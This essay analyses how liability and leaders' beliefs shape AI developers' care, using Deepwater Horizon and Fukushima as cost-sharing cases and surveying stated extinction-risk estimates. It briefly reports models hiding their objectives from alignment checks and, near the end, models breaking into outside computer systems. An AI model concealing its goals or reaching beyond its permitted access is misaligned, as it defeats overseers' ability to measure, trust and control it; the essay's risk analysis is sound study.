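In April 2010, a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. A rough estimate of the harm is $56 billion. The response and clean-up cost about $14 billion, and businesses, residents and local governments lost perhaps $25 billion, judging by what BP paid them. The remaining $17 billion, for damage to nature, comes from a survey that Richard Bishop and colleagues published in *Science* in 2017, which asked Americans what they would pay to prevent another spill like it. At $10 million a life, the deaths add only $110 million.

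In July 2016, BP estimated that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill had cost it $61.6 billion, or $44 billion after tax relief. Later claims added a few billion, and BP's partners and contractors paid roughly $8 billion. BP had little outside insurance, and early estimates of insurers' losses across all the companies ranged from about $1 billion to $4 billion. If insurers paid $2 billion, the companies' shareholders bore about $50 billion, or 89% of the harm, and the public bore 7%. Taxpayers lost nearly $18 billion through BP's tax relief, but the public also received BP's fines. If the true harm was twice as large, shareholders bore 45% of it.

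The law might have let BP pay much less. A 1990 statute capped its liability for economic losses at $75 million, unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP waived the cap under pressure from the White House, and in 2014 a judge found that it had been grossly negligent.

BP was worth roughly $180 billion before the spill, so it could pay. It sold businesses, suspended its dividend and survived. But being able to pay did not make it careful enough. The well was more than a month behind schedule, each extra day cost about $1 million, and a presidential commission found that several time-saving decisions had raised the risk. For owners with $44 billion to lose, an extra day of tests was worth the money if it cut the chance of the disaster by more than 1 in 44,000. BP's managers may have misjudged the danger, or cared more about the schedule than the owners should have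 wanted.

### Who paid for Fukushima

Japanese law made TEPCO, the utility that owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, liable without limit for an accident there, even if it had been careful. In the formula for a developer's share, *π* was close to 100%. But when a tsunami led to meltdowns at three reactors in March 2011, the damage cost far more than TEPCO could pay.

In 2023, the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima nuclear accident at ¥23.4 trillion, or about $200 billion at the exchange rates of the late 2010s. This consists of ¥9.2 trillion to compensate victims, ¥8 trillion to dismantle the reactors and ¥6.2 trillion to remove and store contaminated soil. TEPCO's shares had been worth about ¥3.4 trillion before the accident and lost more than 90% of their value, so shareholders lost about ¥3.2 trillion, equal to 14% of the cost.

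A state-backed fund gave TEPCO money to compensate victims of the Fukushima accident, and in 2012 the fund bought control of the company for ¥1 trillion. TEPCO and other nuclear utilities are repaying the fund over decades, largely with money from their customers' electricity bills, and taxpayers cover some costs directly. Private insurers excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government paid the ¥120 billion of cover that the law required for the plant. The rescue let the old shareholders keep a smaller stake and protected the banks that had lent to TEPCO.

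| | Deepwater Horizon | Fukushima |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated harm | $56 billion | ¥23.4 trillion |
| Borne by shareholders | 89% | 14% |
| Borne by insurers | 4% | almost none |
| Borne by the public | 7% | 86% |

In the last row, the public includes victims, taxpayers and electricity customers. In 2019, the Japan Center for Economic Research put the cost of Fukushima at ¥35 trillion to ¥81 trillion, much higher than the official estimate. That would reduce the shareholders' part to between 4% and 9%. The official estimate leaves out more than 2,000 deaths that local authorities have linked to the disaster's aftermath, many of them of elderly people who had to leave their homes.

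In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, well above its defences, but executives asked for more research instead of building a higher wall. In 2022, a court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion for failing to act, but a higher court overturned the ruling in 2025. The executives may have thought such a wave too unlikely to plan for, so their decision is weak evidence that limited liability made them careless. BP also missed chances to prevent the Deepwater Horizon disaster, even though it, unlike TEPCO, had enough money to pay for the damage it caused.

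### How far this applies to AI developers

In a $20 billion accident, the largest AI developers would resemble the large Texas producers, whose violations hardly changed when they had to buy bonds. BP's example suggests that these developers might still take too little care to prevent such an accident because they are in a hurry or underestimate the risk.

In a $16 trillion pandemic, Anthropic's owners could bear at most 14% of the harm, the same share that TEPCO's shareholders bore. A small oil producer with $140,000 and wells that would cost $1 million to plug would be in a similar position. The Texas evidence suggests that such a producer takes less care. However, every well eventually needs a plug, so the producer knows it will face that cost, while a pandemic might never happen. Blowouts are a closer comparison because they are rare, but Boomhower's evidence is weakest for them.

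The 5% to 9% increase in Akey and Appel's study is a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI. Other federal rules controlled how those plants handled waste, and the average cleanup of one of the country's worst toxic sites cost $43 million. AI developers face fewer safety rules and could cause far more harm than they can pay for, so their response to limited liability could be much larger. It could also be smaller, because their leaders might die in the worst disasters, while chemical company executives rarely live near their companies' landfills.

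The studies apply most directly to small AI companies, which could be ruined by accidents that a large developer could easily pay for. A bond like the one in Texas might make these companies more careful, because an insurer could cover the harm. Without such a bond, stricter liability for large developers might lead them to move some of the riskiest work to companies with almost no assets, as Allied Chemical did with Kepone production.

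## What leaders, staff and investors believe about the risk

People respond to their expected loss, which is the loss they would bear multiplied by the probability they assign to it. Someone who would bear the whole loss but thinks it cannot happen therefore has no reason to be careful. If the chief executive of a $1 trillion company puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, the owners' expected loss is $1 million, less than some developers pay one researcher in a year.

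### What the heads of the companies have said

People in the industry call their estimate of the danger their p(doom). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Nobody can calculate the number. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, puts it at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

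Dario Amodei put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, according to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nolan describes this as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's words also cover catastrophes that many people might survive. In 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Because the wording changed, the move to the top of his earlier range may not mean he had become more worried.

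Elon Musk's estimate of the risk has stayed between 10% and 20% (Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind declined to give a number on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025, but said the risk was not zero and probably not negligible. Sam Altman gives no number either. He worries that people could lose control of AI, or that one person, company or country could use it to dominate everyone else (Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). In a post on X, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that developers already have strong incentives to make their models safe.

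| Leader | Date | Stated view | Event and period | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2015 | "probably the greatest threat" | End of humanity's existence | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
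| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2026 | No figure; "could go very badly" | Loss of control, or extreme concentration of power | Scribner |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025 | No figure; not zero | p(doom), not defined | Fridman's podcast |
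| Elon Musk, xAI | Reported September 2026 | 10–20% | p(doom), not defined | Shontell |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | September 2026 | No figure; incentives favour safety | Any harm from a developer's models | Zuckerberg |

Only Legg gave a time period for his estimate, and the period matters a lot to a leader who mainly fears dying. A 20% chance of extinction spread evenly over the next ten years is about 2.2% a year. Spread over a century, it is about 0.2% a year, and a leader with 40 years to live would face a total risk of about 9%.

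Altman's public tone has changed twice. A few months after calling advanced AI probably the greatest threat to humanity, he said it would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By November 2023 he did not expect people to go extinct. In September 2026 he joined the calls for a slowdown, and he told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to stop development. Musk's actions changed more than his predictions. He says he dragged his feet on AI for years, then decided it would happen with or without him and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

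In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Musk and Zuckerberg did not sign. The statement gave no probability, so people who thought the chance was 1% and people who thought it was 50% could both sign it.

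#### Leaders who are less worried

In 2016, an interviewer asked Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". He now talks about safety more, but his main concern is who controls AI. In July 2026 he said that no single superintelligence could serve everyone's interests at once (Knapp's *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (2026)). In September he distanced himself from calls for a coordinated slowdown and said each company should make its own technology safe (ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026)).

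His post gives two reasons why companies will do so: they face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, and people will not use agents that don't do what they ask. The first is reasonable for a $20 billion accident. But for a $16 trillion pandemic, the middle estimate was that the law would make a $1 trillion company pay for 0.6% of the harm, and after an extinction the company would pay nothing. The second reason covers only failures that bother the user, and a criminal who wants help with a virus would also prefer a model that does what it is asked.

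Zuckerberg's better evidence is that Meta delayed its AI agent, Muse, by several months to work on safety and security, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This shows that competition does not remove all restraint. But an insecure agent could have hurt Meta's own customers, which gave the company a commercial reason to wait. It would not have that reason if the danger were to strangers.

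Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, places Zuckerberg closer to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who thinks AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If these people are sincere, making them bear more of the loss from an extinction would hardly change what they do, because they think its probability is close to zero.

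### What staff believe

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). If he is right, OpenAI's staff race because they underrate the total risk, while Anthropic's staff race because they think their own company adds little to it or even reduces it.

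Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, which is at least three times the chance that a typical 40-year-old American dies of other causes in that time. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI that is far more capable than people to do what people intend. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). That is one manager's impression, but it matters because senior staff have more say over what the company builds.

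Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Hubinger, Marks and Nanda all study AI safety, which attracts people who already worry about the danger, so their estimates are probably higher than those of colleagues who build products.

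OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on September 9, sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). At least one OpenAI director therefore takes the danger as seriously as the note about Alphabet's board imagined, though Christiano describes a risk, not the near-certain death in that story.

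The closest thing to a survey of employees is *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement calling for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories from frontier AI companies on July 28, nearly a quarter of whom signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared for their jobs. Nolan gives a total of more than 1,300. The list shows that many employees want the option of a slowdown, but it doesn't show what the average employee thinks, because the signatories chose themselves and did not state probabilities.

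Surveys of AI researchers in general find less alarm. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The median rose to 10% when the question was about people losing control of AI and this causing such a disaster. Losing control is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so that estimate should have been no higher than the overall one. The difference suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate. Katja Grace and colleagues again found a median of about 5% in a survey published in 2024, according to the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*.

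In RAI's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, 3,718 researchers described in their own words what worried them most. Nearly a quarter mentioned misuse, overuse or uncritical use, and only a small fraction mentioned threats to humanity's existence. Someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misuse, which is already happening. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a later survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

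### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus says that unnamed people inside and outside the company are concerned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run it without appropriate safeguards (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The sentence gives no probability and leaves open whether anyone knows what appropriate safeguards would be. Seven weeks earlier, Hubinger had said that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence.

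Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic admits that its safeguards "are incomplete", and that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned because they are getting better at hiding their objectives. Mowshowitz still thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, in order to make Anthropic sound like a normal business. A prospectus is a poor guide to anyone's private beliefs. Its writers want to mention every serious danger, so that shareholders cannot sue later for not having been told, but they also want to sell the shares. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had mocked this problem in September with a spoof list of risk factors, including one that the company could not determine whether its work was "a Good or Bad Idea".

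The warning did not noticeably deter buyers. On September 6, before Coxon resigned, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave about a 60% chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The first trade valued it at about $2 trillion. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets' estimate of the company's value fell by about 4% after it filed, but he attributes this to disappointing revenue growth. Anthropic's leaders had talked about catastrophe for years, so investors learned little from the wording.

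An investor who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction could still pay as much for Anthropic's shares as one who sees no risk. If everyone dies, shares, bonds and cash all become worthless, so an investor choosing between them only needs to compare what they would be worth if people survive. Suppose that Anthropic's shares would then return 12% a year and bonds 5%. A 10% risk of extinction cuts the expected value of both by a tenth, so the shares still have the higher expected value. A high share price is therefore not evidence that investors dismiss the danger.

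A 1% chance of a disaster that ruined Anthropic but left the bonds intact should lower the share price by only about 1%, or $20 billion for a $2 trillion company. Nobody could pick out a change that small in a share price that rose by 65% between its low and December 3.

### Why people build what they say may kill them

Marks says companies keep developing AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. A leader who believes this about rivals may count only the risk their own work adds to what rivals would create anyway, but should also want everyone to slow down together. Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that fear of rivals was the real motive, because the people who cited a race with China did not raise the idea of a treaty and had not mentioned China when OpenAI began.

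Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that in 2025. Since then, the leaders have called for a slowdown and Altman has alluded to a pact with other developers, which makes the explanation more believable. It also fits Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators by itself but will adopt the rest of *Pacing the Frontier* only if the whole industry does. But on August 28, two weeks before Altman's interview, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. A company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown might do this while it waited for the others, but so might one that only wanted credit for proposing a slowdown, since it wouldn't have to slow down until rivals agreed.

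#### Whether Amodei's figure could be worth it

Large expected benefits could also explain why someone accepts a large risk. After giving his estimate of 10% to 25%, Amodei added that this left a 75% to 90% chance that everything would go fine. Suppose the catastrophe he described would certainly kill him and refusing to build AI would remove the risk. The formula for the largest risk a selfish leader would accept then gives the gain he would need to go ahead. The table assumes 40 more years of life and, for the rows on money, consumption of 1,000 times the average.

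| What a selfish leader would need | For a 10% risk | For a 25% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement in the value of their life | 11% | 33% |
| Increase in consumption, logarithmic formula | 4 times as much | 74 times as much |
| Increase in consumption, capped formula | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |
| Extra years of life, with no gain in money | 4.4 | 13.3 |

Money alone is a poor explanation for accepting a 25% risk, but longer life is a plausible one. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested that AI might help double the human lifespan, which would add far more than 13 years. For society as a whole, Jones used the capped formula's curvature to calculate limits on tolerable risk of 4.9% if AI only sped up growth and 29% if it also halved the death rate. Amodei's whole range lies between these limits, so whether his figure is tolerable depends mostly on how much longer AI would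 let people live.

A leader who thinks rivals would create most of the risk anyway should count only the years of life gained because their company brings new treatments sooner, not the whole increase in lifespan, because those rivals would probably develop most of the new medicine too. Those gains could be much smaller and still offset the risk the company adds. If stopping would lower a 10% risk only to 9%, about five extra months of life would be enough.

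#### Optimism and habit

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the people who run these companies are the ones who could convince themselves that building superintelligence would be all right. They write that some people in 2015 already thought aligning it might be as hard as launching a rocket, but that none of those people founded OpenAI.

Suppose the real risk is 20%, and people able to start an AI company have estimates spread evenly from 0% to 40%, so their average estimate is correct. If only those with estimates below 10% go ahead, the average founder thinks the risk is 5%. Even if the law made these founders bear the whole harm, they would spend on precautions as though they bore a quarter of it.

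The stated figures only partly fit this. Amodei and Musk put the risk higher than the typical AI researcher's 5%, so founders are not simply the people who think AI is safe. They may be people who expected AI to become very powerful, which makes both the danger and the rewards look larger, and who trusted themselves to handle it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die, so even 25% looks optimistic to them. Resignations like Coxon's could make a company more optimistic over time by removing worried people, but if Marks is right about senior staff, Anthropic has kept many of them.

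People may also get used to a high risk. According to the supplement, anaesthetists in the 1950s lost between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and this rate hardly changed for more than two decades. They studied the deaths extensively, but the rate seemed low compared with other medical risks. It fell by a factor of about 100 after they adopted simple monitoring standards. AI researchers who regularly hear colleagues put the risk from AI above 10% may likewise stop finding such estimates shocking. Bridge engineers, by comparison, generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. The anaesthetists were risking other people's lives, however, so their example is weaker evidence about leaders who would also die in a catastrophe.

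#### Statements made for effect

Some critics think the warnings are marketing, and that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic's listing, and Axios reported that many people took it as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suspect that talk of the end of the world helped some founders raise money in 2015 from people who believed it more sincerely than the founders did.

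But if such warnings were simply good for business, Zuckerberg and Huang would have the same reason to make them. Leaders can also play down the danger to influence others. The journalist Cade Metz reports that Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers use milder language in the press than in private, and the careful wording of the prospectus is consistent with this. If he is right, some leaders believe the risk is greater than they say publicly.

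Actions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence of belief than interviews. Coxon left Anthropic about ten weeks before its shares began trading, which is hard to explain as marketing for the company. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training to investigate models that had broken into outside computer systems. But both were also reportedly working on more powerful models at the time.
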